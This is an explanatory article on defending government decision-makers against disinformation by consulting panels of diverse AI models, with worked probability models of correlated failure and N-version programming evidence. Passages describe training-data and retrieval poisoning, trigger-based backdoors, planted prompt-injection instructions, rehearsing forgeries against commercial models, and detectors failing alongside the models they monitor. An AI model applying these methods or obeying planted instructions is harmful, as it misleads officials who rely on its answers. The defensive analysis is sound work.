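# Using independently trained AI models and diverse data sources to resist correlated manipulation

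## Several AI advisors against one deception campaign

A large language model learns statistical patterns from a large collection of text and answers questions in ordinary language. Officials use these models to summarise news, draft assessments and look up facts. The answers depend heavily on the text the models draw on, so anyone who can alter that text has some chance of altering the advice. One possible safeguard is to put the same question to a panel of AI models and compare or combine their answers. Officials hope that models from different developers, with different training data, will not all repeat the same falsehood. How well this works depends on how much the models actually differ and on which stage of producing an answer the adversary interferes with.

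Suppose a defence minister's office asks three models from three developers whether a village near the front line has fallen. It has not, but the night before, an adversary published a few dozen pages reporting its capture, including a copy of a regional news site, a blog in the voice of a resident, and an entry in an online encyclopedia of the war. If one model answers that the village has fallen and the other two find no good evidence for it, the minister's staff will check by telephone. If all three answer that it has fallen, she may order a withdrawal from positions that nobody was threatening, and their agreement will have made her more confident in the mistake. In a real case from August 2026, a model answered that Russian forces had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, a claim by Russia's defence ministry that the Global Disinformation Index treats as false in *Russia benefitting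 from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026).

A panel of models from three companies may help because the companies employ different staff, filter text by different rules and train their models at different times, so a falsehood that gets past one company may fail at the next. But their training data may differ much less, because developers collect much of their text from the same public web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, point out that several well-known open training collections rest almost entirely on one free web archive, Common Crawl. The journalists Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026), in *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, found apparent traces of one debunked story in answers from more than one developer's chatbot, though they inferred the link between the story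 and the answers. The minister's own analysts may also be a weaker check than they seem. Researchers at Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) observe that human analysts and AI systems now both draw on Wikipedia, scientific collections and open datasets, so one corrupted source can mislead both.

### The adversary

The most important adversary for a panel is an outsider with money and patience. This attacker can publish pages, buy lapsed web domains, edit open encyclopedias and comment on other people's articles, but cannot tamper with any developer's computers, training code or finished model. Graf and colleagues assume such an attacker and stress that the influence is indirect, because the attacker does not control which pages a developer collects and can only raise the odds that planted material is among them.

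An attacker can make up for this weakness in two ways. Some developers publish their filtering tools, so the attacker can run planted text through them and rewrite it until it passes. The attacker can also buy access to the same commercial models as the ministry, ask them the minister's question in advance, and adjust the pages until all three give the wrong answer. This rehearsal works for documents that a model looks up when someone asks a question, but not for text planted in training data, because an outsider cannot repeat training on the scale of a commercial model.

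A rarer adversary is an insider who works for a developer as an employee or contractor, or supplies its data. INSS lists insiders among the plausible actors, along with states, state-aligned groups, criminals and business rivals. Insiders can reach stages that outsiders cannot, though usually at only one company at a time.

### How a model comes to give an answer

*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage. The model learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across a vast body of text, mostly from the web, and picks up claims about the world as a by-product. Planted text has a long way to travel before it counts. Graf and colleagues divide the journey into three hurdles. A page must accept the text in the first place, as a page with open comments does. The crawler (the program that collects pages) must capture it, and the software that reduces the page to plain text must keep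 it. Then it must survive the developer's filters for duplication, language and quality. The chance that a planted text ends up in the training data is the product of the three:

P(included) = P(page accepts it) × P(captured, if accepted) × P(not filtered out, if accepted and captured)

An attacker who wants *n* documents to survive must therefore try about *n* divided by this probability, which is why such campaigns rely on automation and bulk. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes one shortcut. Some publishers of training data distribute a list of web addresses and leave the downloading to others, so an attacker can buy a domain on the list and replace its content.

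None of this has any effect until a developer next collects data, trains a model and releases it. The delay is typically months and can exceed a year, but the effect lasts, since removing it may require retraining the model from scratch. Pretraining is therefore too slow for spreading false claims about a village attacked this morning. It is better suited to lasting falsehoods about which country the region belongs to, or whether a certain institute is a reliable source on the war. *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation*, published in The Cipher Brief, describes leaked Russian plans for reference sites and fake think tanks that would shape what AI systems treat as reliable. If such a plan worked, AI systems would be more likely to trust a later page about the village from the fake think tank.

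*Post-training* shapes how the model answers. In a common version, the developer trains the model on demonstrations of good answers, then asks people which of two answers they prefer, fits a second model that predicts those preferences, and uses the predictions as rewards in further training. Post-training uses far less data than pretraining, and the public has little access to that data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) uses this difference in access to distinguish the two kinds of attack, since anybody can put a page on the web but an attack on post-training requires access to a later part of the pipeline. The distinction is weaker where a developer recruits large numbers of people to write or rate answers, because an adversary could gain access by applying for the work. Any effect arrives with the next release of the model, perhaps weeks or months later. It would more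 likely be a habit, such as repeating military communiqués without a caveat, than a false claim about one village.

*Retrieval* lets a model answer questions about matters its training never covered, such as this morning's news. A search program finds relevant documents, and the application pastes passages from them into the model's input. The adversary needs only a page that the search program ranks highly, and a handful of pages may be enough when the subject is a village with hardly any press coverage (a data void). Planted pages can affect answers within hours, sooner than they could through training. The Cipher Brief recounts an investigation for Chinese state television in which researchers flooded the web with reviews of a fitness tracker that did not exist, and chatbots were recommending it the same day.

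The *prompt* is everything the model receives when someone asks a question: standing instructions from whoever set up the application, the question itself, and the retrieved passages. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses to the fact that these all arrive in one stream, with no separate channel for commands. A sentence hidden in a planted page can therefore act immediately as an instruction, such as to disregard every other source. A ministry can also mislead its own models without an attacker's help. If an aide asks *when* a village fell, and it has not fallen, all three models receive the same false premise.

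The last step merges the answers, and an adversary who controls it does not need to mislead the panel. An official can read the answers side by side, a program can count votes, or a fourth model can write a summary. The fourth model has training data and weaknesses of its own, and if it comes from the same developer as one of the other three, that developer's mistakes count twice. Because it takes the three answers as input, an instruction that one model copied from a planted page can pass into the summary. The same can happen in agents, which feed the output of one step into the next. Adding a model that screens for tampering does not fully solve the problem, because, as Vassilev and colleagues warn, such detectors may fail on the same occasions as the models they monitor.

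### Accident, manipulation and backdoor

A wrong answer may be an accident, caused for example by an outdated page, a bad translation or two villages with the same name, or it may be the result of deliberate manipulation. The minister cannot tell which by looking at the answer. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and other American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies, notes that third-party data may contain both accidental errors and manipulation. Unlike an accident, manipulation is targeted, because an adversary chooses the question, the moment and, after some testing, the weakest models. So even if three models have rarely made the same accidental mistake, that is only indirect evidence that they would rarely accept the same planted one.

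Poisoning means planting material in the data that a model learns from or retrieves, in order to change its answers. Vassilev and colleagues use the word only for attacks during training, and call tampering with documents at the time of the question "indirect prompt injection". The wider sense is more useful for a panel, because the same planted page can mislead the models as a search result this week and end up in their successors' training data next year.

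A backdoor is hidden behaviour, learned from poisoned data, that appears only in response to a particular trigger. A model with a backdoor might answer correctly about every village on the map except when the question contains a certain phrase or an unusual spelling. Routine tests will miss it unless a tester happens to use the trigger. INSS discusses the strategic appeal of this kind of poisoning, which an adversary can plant in peacetime and leave dormant until a crisis. If only one of the three models carries the backdoor, the other two will contradict it when the trigger appears, even if earlier tests never found the trigger.

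That advantage disappears if the poisoned material reached all three. A common-mode channel is a source, supplier or method that several models share, through which one act of tampering can affect them all. The term comes from engineering, where a common-mode failure disables the main system and its backup together, as when a flood disables two pumps in the same basement. Such a channel could be a web archive, a search index, a firm that supplies human raters, or a prompt that a ministry reuses for every model.

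Lautman's newsletter article *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* gives a possible example. A software engineer asked chatbots from three developers for maps of Ukraine, found occupied Crimea marked as Russian on all of them, and attributed this partly to an entry in one open mapping database. This is weak evidence, since it is a secondhand report of one person's tests. But an entry in a shared source could cause the same error in several chatbots, whether it came from a propagandist or a cartographic convention.

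### What a panel is for

The most obvious aim is fewer wrong answers. If the minister's office follows the majority of three models, an adversary must mislead two of them, and when one model makes an accidental mistake, the other two can outvote it. The second benefit may be larger in daily use, since most wrong answers are accidental.

A panel can also help detect tampering, since even one sound model can reveal a problem by disagreeing with the others. If the planted pages mislead two of the three models, the majority answer will be wrong, but the third model's different answer still gives the staff a reason to telephone the district. The staff won't see this warning if the program reports only the majority answer. Disagreement doesn't show which model is right, and models also disagree for reasons other than tampering, so a ministry that wants to use a panel for detection has to pay for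 people to follow up.

Misleading three models through three separate channels takes three operations, each with its own expense and risk of exposure, so some adversaries will give up or choose another target. This deterrent fails where a common-mode channel exists, because the attacker can then mislead the second and third models at almost no extra expense. Using several models can also help an adversary who wants delay and does not care whether the minister believes the story, since misleading one model at the right time is enough to set off the alarm.

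### Three ways for models to differ

Diversity of developers limits the damage that an insider, a stolen password or a careless release at one company can do. By itself, it doesn't guarantee that the models were trained on different data. Many developers adapt a model that another organisation has published instead of training one from scratch, so three suppliers may be selling versions of the same original. The NSA guidance warns that inaccurate material harms the models trained on it and any further models built on them.

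Models have diverse training data when they learned from different text. This is the kind of diversity that matters for poisoned pretraining. Buyers cannot easily verify it because commercial developers seldom publish their collections, and a count of shared documents can overstate or understate how much two collections differ on the relevant topic. Two collections may share no pages and still contain the same false report because different sites copied it from one agency. They may also overlap heavily on cooking and football but differ on the war.

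Diversity of retrieved evidence means that the models receive different documents for the same question. For the village, it matters more than the other two. Three models that query one search engine are likely to receive many of the same planted pages, even if they were trained differently. Asking one model three times, once each with the army's own reports, satellite analysis and the open web, might resist the deception better than asking three models that share one set of search results. The ministry would then depend entirely on one developer, however. A ministry worried about false news from the front should therefore find out which search engine its first two models use before it pays for a third.

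## The probability of fooling one model, most models or all of them

Suppose a planted report that the village has fallen has a one-in-five chance of fooling each of the minister's three models. Its chance of fooling two or all three depends on whether the models tend to fail on the same reports. The calculation is easiest if their failures are independent, meaning that knowing one model accepted the report would not change the estimated chance that either of the others did.

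### Three independent models

Probabilities of independent events multiply, so all three models accept the report with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%. Exactly two accept it with probability 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.096, or 9.6%, where the factor of 3 is there because any of the three models can be the one that rejects it. A majority therefore accepts the report 0.8% + 9.6% = 10.4% of the time.

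In this example, following the majority of three models roughly halves the risk of accepting a planted falsehood, from 20% with one model to 10.4%. The joint fooling rate, the share of planted falsehoods that every model on the panel accepts, falls much further, from 20% with one model to 0.8% with three. No model dissents in these cases, so there is no disagreement to reveal the error. When the majority is wrong, the remaining model contradicts it 92% of the time (9.6 of the 10.4 percentage points).

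The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published a general result about majorities in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a group that votes between two alternatives, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its two premises in modern form:

- *Independence.* Whether some voters are right has no bearing on the probability that the others are.
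- *Competence.* Every voter has the same probability of being right, and it exceeds one half.

If both conditions hold, the probability that the majority is correct rises towards 1 as the group grows (keeping the number of members odd to avoid ties). This is because the share of correct votes in a large group settles near each model's probability of being correct, which is above one half. If each model resists the planted report 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time with three models, 94.2% with five and 98.0% with nine.

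If each model is more likely than not to be fooled, each extra pair of models makes the majority answer less reliable. For example, a forgery that fools each model 60% of the time, independently of the others, fools a majority of three models 64.8% of the time and a majority of nine 73.3% of the time.

A failure of independence is harder to see, because the minister's three models can make related errors even though they never exchange information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that voters who have no influence on each other may still have been exposed to the same witness reports, concepts or methods. Such common causes usually make voters right or wrong together.

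### A cause that all three models share

Engineers can calculate how much common-mode failures weaken backup equipment. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading the development of these methods. The simplest is the beta-factor model. According to PTC's software documentation, *Beta Factor Model*, it separates individual failures from common-cause failures and assumes that every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs. Beta is the share of each component's failures that come from the common cause. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat call the beta-factor model the de facto model because the safety standard IEC 61508 considers it.

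If beta is one half for the minister's panel, each model still accepts 20% of planted reports, but half of that 20% comes from events that fool all three models, such as a false entry in a reference work they all use.

1. The shared event has probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.
2. In the other 0.9 of cases, each model can still fail by itself, with some probability *q*. Its total must remain 0.2, so 0.1 + 0.9*q* = 0.2, which makes *q* = 1/9, or about 0.111.
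3. All three models accept the falsehood with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ = 0.1012, or 10.1%.
4. Exactly two accept it with probability 0.9 × 3 × (1/9)² × (8/9) = 0.0296, or 3.0%.
5. A majority therefore accepts it about 13.1% of the time.

A ministry that tested the models one at a time would find no difference from the first example, since each still fails 20% of the time. But the chance that a majority is fooled has risen by about a quarter, from 10.4% to 13.1%, and the chance that all the models are fooled has risen more than twelvefold, from 0.8% to 10.1%. When the majority is wrong, at least one model now dissents only 23% of the time, down from 92%.

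Even a small common cause raises the chance of fooling every model proportionally much more than the chance of fooling a majority. If beta is one tenth, the majority fails 10.7% of the time, which few tests would distinguish from 10.4%, but the joint fooling rate more than triples to 2.6%. Larger panels do not solve the problem, as the following figures for a beta of one half show.

| Models on the panel | Majority accepts, independent | Majority accepts, shared cause | All accept, independent | All accept, shared cause |
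|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% | 0.03% | 10.0% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% | 0.00005% | 10.0% |

With a shared cause, both failure rates level off at 10%, the probability of the shared event. Better models hardly help either. With three models, halving each model's own failure probability *q* would lower the joint fooling rate only from 10.12% to 10.02%, whereas halving the probability of the shared event would lower it to 5.1%.

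### The effective number of votes

A panel of three such models carries less information than three independent ones. The effective number of votes is the number of fully independent models that would carry the same information as the panel. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) traces the formula to work by Kish in 1965, and *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) makes the same point about estimates with correlated errors.

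The derivation, which *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out in a few lines, starts by scoring each model 1 if it accepts the falsehood and 0 if it does not. If *p* is the probability of accepting, each score has variance *p*(1 − *p*). Let *r* be the error correlation, which is 0 when two models fail together only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always fail together. The covariance of any two scores is then *r p*(1 − *p*). The average score of *k* models has a variance made up of *k* variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances, divided by *k*²:

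Var(average) = [*k p*(1 − *p*) + *k*(*k* − 1) *r p*(1 − *p*)] / *k*² = *p*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*] / *k*

For *m* independent models the variance would be *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*. Setting the two equal gives

*m* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The panel has *k* effective votes when *r* = 0 and one when *r* = 1. Dividing the formula's numerator and denominator by *k* gives 1 / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*). As *k* grows, (1 − *r*)/*k* shrinks toward zero, so the number of effective votes can never exceed 1/*r*.

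For the minister's panel, the probability that any two models both accept the falsehood is 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)² = 0.111. If the models were independent, it would be 0.04. The difference, 0.071, is the covariance, and dividing it by the variance of 0.16 gives a correlation, *r*, of about 0.44. Three models then count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.44), or about 1.6 independent votes. Nine count as 2.0, and the limit is 2.25 however many are added, so no number of such models would match three independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured a higher correlation, 0.56, among three leading models from different developers, though on ordinary mistakes in judging answers and not on planted falsehoods.

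The effective number describes the spread of the panel's average and is a poor guide to how often the panel fails. Hossain and colleagues caution that it does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses it to approximate that accuracy, treating the votes as a bell curve with only the effective number of independent voters. For the minister's three models, this method gives a majority failure rate of about 17%, when the exact figure is 13.1%. The error is more dangerous for silent failures, where every model accepts the falsehood, because the effective number makes them seem rarer than they are. Two independent models would both accept a falsehood 4% of the time, but all the models in the nine-model panel, which has two effective votes, do so 10% of the time.

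One reason is that *r* only describes pairs. Three models could each fail 20% of the time, with a correlation of 0.44 between every pair, and still fail in very different patterns. If they failed only singly or all together, a majority would be wrong 11.1% of the time, and all three would be wrong each time. If no model ever failed alone, and usually exactly two failed together, a majority would be wrong 28.9% of the time and all three only 2.2%. To find its joint fooling rate, a ministry has to count the cases in which all its models failed.

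### When every juror sees the same evidence

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, consider a common cause that no court can remove. If the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, every juror hears about the hair, and so would a thousand further jurors. Condorcet's premises fit a different situation, in which each juror inspects the scene separately and comes back with a clue of his own. In Dietrich and List's model the truth affects the evidence, and only the evidence affects the votes. They replace Condorcet's two premises with three:

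- *Common signal.* The votes depend on the truth only through the evidence. Once the evidence is fixed, it makes no difference to the votes whether the defendant did it.
- *Independence given the evidence.* Among juries that have seen the same evidence, one juror's vote does not help to predict another's.
- *Competence given the evidence.* Whatever the evidence, each juror has a better than even chance of reading it as an ideal observer would. This observer draws the best possible conclusion from the evidence but does not know the truth.

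From these premises they prove that as a jury grows, the probability that its majority reaches the ideal observer's verdict approaches one. That verdict is wrong whenever the evidence is misleading, so the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Adding jurors cannot raise it above that limit, because they can correct only each other's misreadings of the evidence.

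Suppose the pages a search returns about front-line villages are misleading 15% of the time, and each model reads them as an ideal observer would 90% of the time. A single model is right if the pages are sound and it reads them well, or if they are misleading and it misreads them, so it is right 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 78% of the time. The majority of three models matches the ideal reading 97.2% of the time, so it is right 0.85 × 0.972 + 0.15 × 0.028 = 83.0% of the time. The majority of nine models is right 84.9% of the time, and adding more models cannot raise this above 85%.

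Models that read the pages more accurately are more likely to all be wrong together. With these figures, all three are wrong 11.0% of the time. The pages are misleading in 15% of cases, but in some of those at least one model misreads them and gets the right answer by accident. If every model read the pages perfectly, the majority would be right 85% of the time instead of 83%, but all three would be wrong in the other 15% of cases and the models would never disagree.

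How much the minister should trust a unanimous answer depends on whether the models have read the same pages. Suppose her analysts put the chance that the village had fallen at 10% before they asked the models. If she treated the three models as independent, each right 78% of the time, their unanimous "yes" should raise that to 83%. If they have all read the same pages, Dietrich and List's formula gives 38%, and infinitely many models would raise it only to 39%. A ministry that required 95% confidence before ordering a withdrawal could never reach it by asking more models about the same pages. Similarly, in Dietrich and List's account, a court may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt even with a unanimous jury of ten million.

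The fit between jurors and AI models is imperfect. Models with different training each bring some evidence of their own, which can lift a panel above the cap on questions of history or geography, though not on last night's fighting. The third premise may also fail. An ideal observer might notice that every page about the village's capture appeared within the same few hours, and disregard them all. If most of the models miss this, they will probably be wrong even though the evidence would have led an ideal observer to the right answer, and the panel will do worse than 85%. Dietrich and Spiekermann allow for such cases in *Jury Theorems* with a weaker premise. Voters may be more often wrong than right on some problems, provided that, for any given margin, their chance of being right is above one half by that margin more often than it is below one half by the same margin. Larger groups still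 do better under this premise, but they never approach certainty.

### An adversary chooses the shared cause

These percentages are averages over many reports, and the report an adversary attacks will not be an average one. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that a person who judges most court cases correctly may still judge most cases wrongly within a narrower class, such as those in which a guilty defendant has an alibi. Chance partly determines which class a court case falls into, whereas a disinformation campaign deliberately tries to move one question, on one particular night, into the class that most voters judge wrongly.

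The ministry may not be able to tell from its records that this has happened. Suppose it asks a thousand questions a year, and an adversary attacks five of them with campaigns that each have a 70% chance of fooling the whole panel. The attacks would add about three or four unanimous errors, which would barely change the panel's measured accuracy. But the five attacked questions are likely to be the ones that matter most.

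Rehearsal also makes real independence between the models less useful. Suppose an attacker tests a hundred drafts of a planted page and will publish only one that works. If each draft has a 0.8% chance of fooling all three models, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. This assumes that the drafts succeed or fail independently. Similar drafts would tend to fail together, which would lower the figure, but an attacker who learned from each failure could raise it.

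A strong third model does not protect the majority vote, because the adversary can also concentrate on the two weakest models. A ministry that monitors only the average correlation may miss this. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a subgroup of a panel, the measured correlation can fall while the majority's decisions get worse.

### When a majority of honest models is enough

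A model is honest here if the adversary has not affected its answer to the question, and corrupted otherwise. If honest models always answered correctly, they would only need to outnumber the corrupted ones. A panel would then need 2*f* + 1 models to withstand *f* corrupted ones, so a panel of three would withstand one corrupted model and a panel of five would withstand two.

Honest models also make mistakes, so a bare majority of honest models may not be enough. Suppose one of the minister's three models has a backdoor and gives the adversary's answer, while the other two are each wrong 20% of the time, independently. The majority is right only if both honest models are right, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. It is wrong 36% of the time, nearly twice as often as one honest model. With one corrupted model among five, the majority is wrong 18.1% of the time, and with one among seven,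 9.9%. The three-model panel works much better as an alarm triggered by disagreement than as a vote, because all three models give the wrong answer only 4% of the time.

On a yes-or-no question, every mistake supports the same wrong answer. But when the minister asks where the front line runs, accidental mistakes tend to scatter across different answers, so the correct one can come first with well under half the votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes an extension of Condorcet's theorem to such cases, which requires only that each voter be more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one. A planted falsehood removes much of this advantage because the models that accept it give the same wrong answer.

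A majority of models can still be right when they all share a poisoned source, if it sways only some of them. Dietrich and Spiekermann report a result about voters who each have some probability *s* of copying an opinion leader and otherwise judge for themselves, correctly with probability *p*. If a planted page takes the leader's place, a model is right only if it ignores the page and then judges correctly, which has probability (1 − *s*)*p*. A very large panel stays reliable as long as this probability exceeds one half, which means *s* must be below 1 − 1/(2*p*). For models that are right 80% of the time without the page, the limit is 37.5%. In small panels, *s* must be well below the limit. If three such models each follow the page 30% of the time, their majority is right only 59% of the time.

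Above that limit, adding models that read the same page makes the majority less reliable. The ministry then needs to get evidence from elsewhere, such as a phone call to the district, or give each model different documents so that one poisoned source can corrupt only one vote.

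## What software engineering learned from independently built versions

Engineers have combined the results of separately built programs since the late 1970s. In N-version programming, several people or teams each write a program to the same specification without consulting each other. A computer runs all the versions on the same input, and a voter takes the majority result. Two versions are enough if the system only needs to detect an error. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) gives the example of the Airbus A310, where two programs controlled the slats and flaps and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. Swedish State Railways ran a similar pair near Gothenburg and turned the signals red when the two disagreed. Supporters expected people who worked separately to make different mistakes,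 so that two versions would seldom fail on the same input.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson tested that expectation with 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system that reads radar data, checks fifteen conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from one specification, which the researchers had corrected based on an earlier experiment, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. A program entered the experiment once it had passed 200 random tests. Each program got a different set of tests, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran each program on a million random inputs and compared its results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

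Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But 1,255 inputs caused at least two versions to fail, and two of those inputs caused eight to fail. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*. The actual number was about 100 standard deviations higher, more than the 2.33 needed to reject independence with 99% confidence.

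The common faults that Knight and Leveson traced all involved programs from both universities, which suggests that they didn't come from bad habits picked up at one of them. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically sound but can give a different result when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student, checking whether three points lie on a line, forgot one of the two possible arrangements. This mistake caused one version to fail on 231 inputs and another to fail on 37 of those same inputs. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, not the specification.

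Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated from the same data that voting still helped: a majority of three versions failed about 37 times per million inputs, against 698 times for a single version. This was a nineteenfold improvement, but it would have been more than 600-fold if versions with the same individual failure rates had failed independently. An engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the majority's failure rate by a factor of more than thirty.

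### The critics and the reply

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of the method at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three of his former students. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes their objections at length. They called the experiment a small classroom exercise with too little testing, and argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults before the versions ran together. Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The critics considered the longer specification in a later UCLA study a better model, but it had told programmers which algorithms to use, which left them less room to differ.

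The critics also claimed to have obtained different results, but they had counted identical faults and had not tested whether failures coincided more often than by chance. Counting identical faults can miss coincident failures, because different faults in unrelated parts of two programs can cause both to fail on the same input. A NASA experiment with twenty programs, whose team included one of the critics, did test for coincident failures and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

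One of the objections matters more for a panel of advisors than it did for aircraft. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only when several versions make *similar* errors at the same time. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no result has also failed, since the extra versions are meant to keep it working. A pilot would agree with them, but if the minister's three models name three different villages as lost, her staff will at least know that something is wrong. The figure of 1,255 counts every coincident failure, whether or not the versions gave the same wrong result, so it does not show how often comparing their answers would have failed to reveal an error.

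### Why separate work is not enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programmers who never meet can fail together. For each input *x*, let *θ*(*x*) be the share of all the programmers who might have done the job whose programs would fail on it. Two programmers picked at random both fail on *x* with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

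P(both fail) = E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*)

If failures were independent, there would be only the first term. The second term, the variance of *θ*, is positive unless every input is equally hard. So when some inputs are harder than others, separately written programs fail together more often than they would by chance, even if their authors share no source, supplier or method.

The same reasoning applies to planted reports. Suppose a fifth of them would each fool 60% of the models the ministry could buy, and the rest would each fool 10%. A model picked at random still accepts 20% of the planted reports, as in the earlier examples. But three models picked this way all accept a planted report 4.4% of the time, compared with 0.8% if their errors were independent, and a majority accepts it 15.2% of the time instead of 10.4%.

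Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in 1989 to versions built by different methods, each with its own difficult inputs. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, describe how covariance then takes the place of variance:

P(both fail) = E[*θ*_A] × E[*θ*_B] + Cov(*θ*_A, *θ*_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, so the two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose the ministry finds a second kind of model that never accepts the good forgeries but accepts 25% of the other reports. It also accepts 20% overall, but if the ministry uses one model of each kind, both will accept a planted report only 2% of the time, half the rate for independent models.

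The improvement from voting among a given set of versions is hard to predict. Littlewood and colleagues found that, in the 1986 data, voting generally brought a larger proportional improvement after they discarded the least reliable versions. The NASA data showed the opposite tendency, and improvements ranged from about twofold to 64-fold across six test conditions. A ministry therefore can't assume that its panel will improve results as much as someone else's did, or as much as its own did before an upgrade.

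### Programs written by language models

N-version programming was expensive because someone had to pay for each version, but language models have made extra versions cheap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with the original specification. It combined five coding agents (tools in which a language model writes and revises software), 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry test. At least two programs failed on the same input in 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many programs made the same geometry mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in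 all three programming languages and with several agents.

Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible groups of three never failed. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. The groups that did fail were wrong on about 416 inputs on average and never on more than 419. This narrow range suggests that nearly all the failures left after voting belonged to one shared set.

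*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study, covering twelve models and 224 programming problems. A majority vote among three programs gave 43% of the improvement that independence would have given, and a vote among five gave 44%. When all three programs came from one model, the vote gave 27%. Using different prompts made little difference. The most reliable pair of models solved 97% of the problems by voting, but the stronger of the two solved 98% alone. A ministry that only wants fewer wrong answers might therefore do better with the best single model, though it would lose the warning that a second one can give.

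Failures also coincided more strongly on extreme inputs, such as the largest that a problem allows, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation. Nogueira and colleagues read some of the faulty programs and found that different symptoms often had the same cause. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most used the same faulty shortcut, which considered the overall size of a grid and ignored how its contents were arranged. Models that seem to make different mistakes in a routine test may therefore share a weakness that an adversary could exploit. The study left out the largest models available, and its stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of the other models, so the figures may not hold for the best current systems.

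Almeida and colleagues looked for the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller had predicted. They paired programs written by language models with programs that people had written years earlier, and counted a pair as failing only when both programs were wrong. On one of three tasks, some of these mixed pairs failed less often than independent programs would have. On another, where each program failed about once in 100,000 inputs, a mixed pair was 407 times as reliable as a single program, compared with 212 times for a pair written by people and 119 times for a pair written by language models. If the programs had failed independently, a pair would have been 100,000 times as reliable. They warn that estimates at such low failure rates are fragile, because a single remaining fault can dominate them. Still, the result suggests that a human analyst might add more to the minister's panel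 than a fourth model would, provided the analyst does not read the same pages as the models.

### From accidents to attacks

These experiments did not test inputs chosen by an attacker, who would look for those on which *θ* is high. Computer security researchers have developed at least two methods that use diversity to resist deliberate attacks without assuming that failures are independent.

The first concerns compilers, the programs that translate source code, which people can read, into an executable, which a machine can run. An attacker can plant a Trojan (a hidden malicious function) in a compiler's executable, so that it inserts malicious code into other programs and into new copies of itself. Nobody will find the Trojan by reading the source code, because it exists only in the executable. David A. Wheeler, in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009),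 gives a way to expose it with a second, separately built compiler. The suspect compiler has a parent, the compiler that produced its executable, which is often just an earlier version of itself. The check has three steps:

1. Compile the parent's source code with the second compiler. The new executable will differ from the old parent's, because the two compilers translate differently, but it should do the same job.
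2. Use this new parent to compile the source code of the suspect compiler.
3. Compare the result, bit for bit, with the suspect executable.

If the second compiler is uncorrupted, so is the new parent, and it will compile the suspect's source code exactly as an uncorrupted original parent would have. A Trojan that exists only in the suspect executable will therefore show up as a difference. The method works only if the parent always gives the same output for the same input and the second compiler can compile the parent's source code. A match proves only that the executable corresponds to its source code, which someone still has to read. Wheeler demonstrated the technique on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and the widely used GCC.

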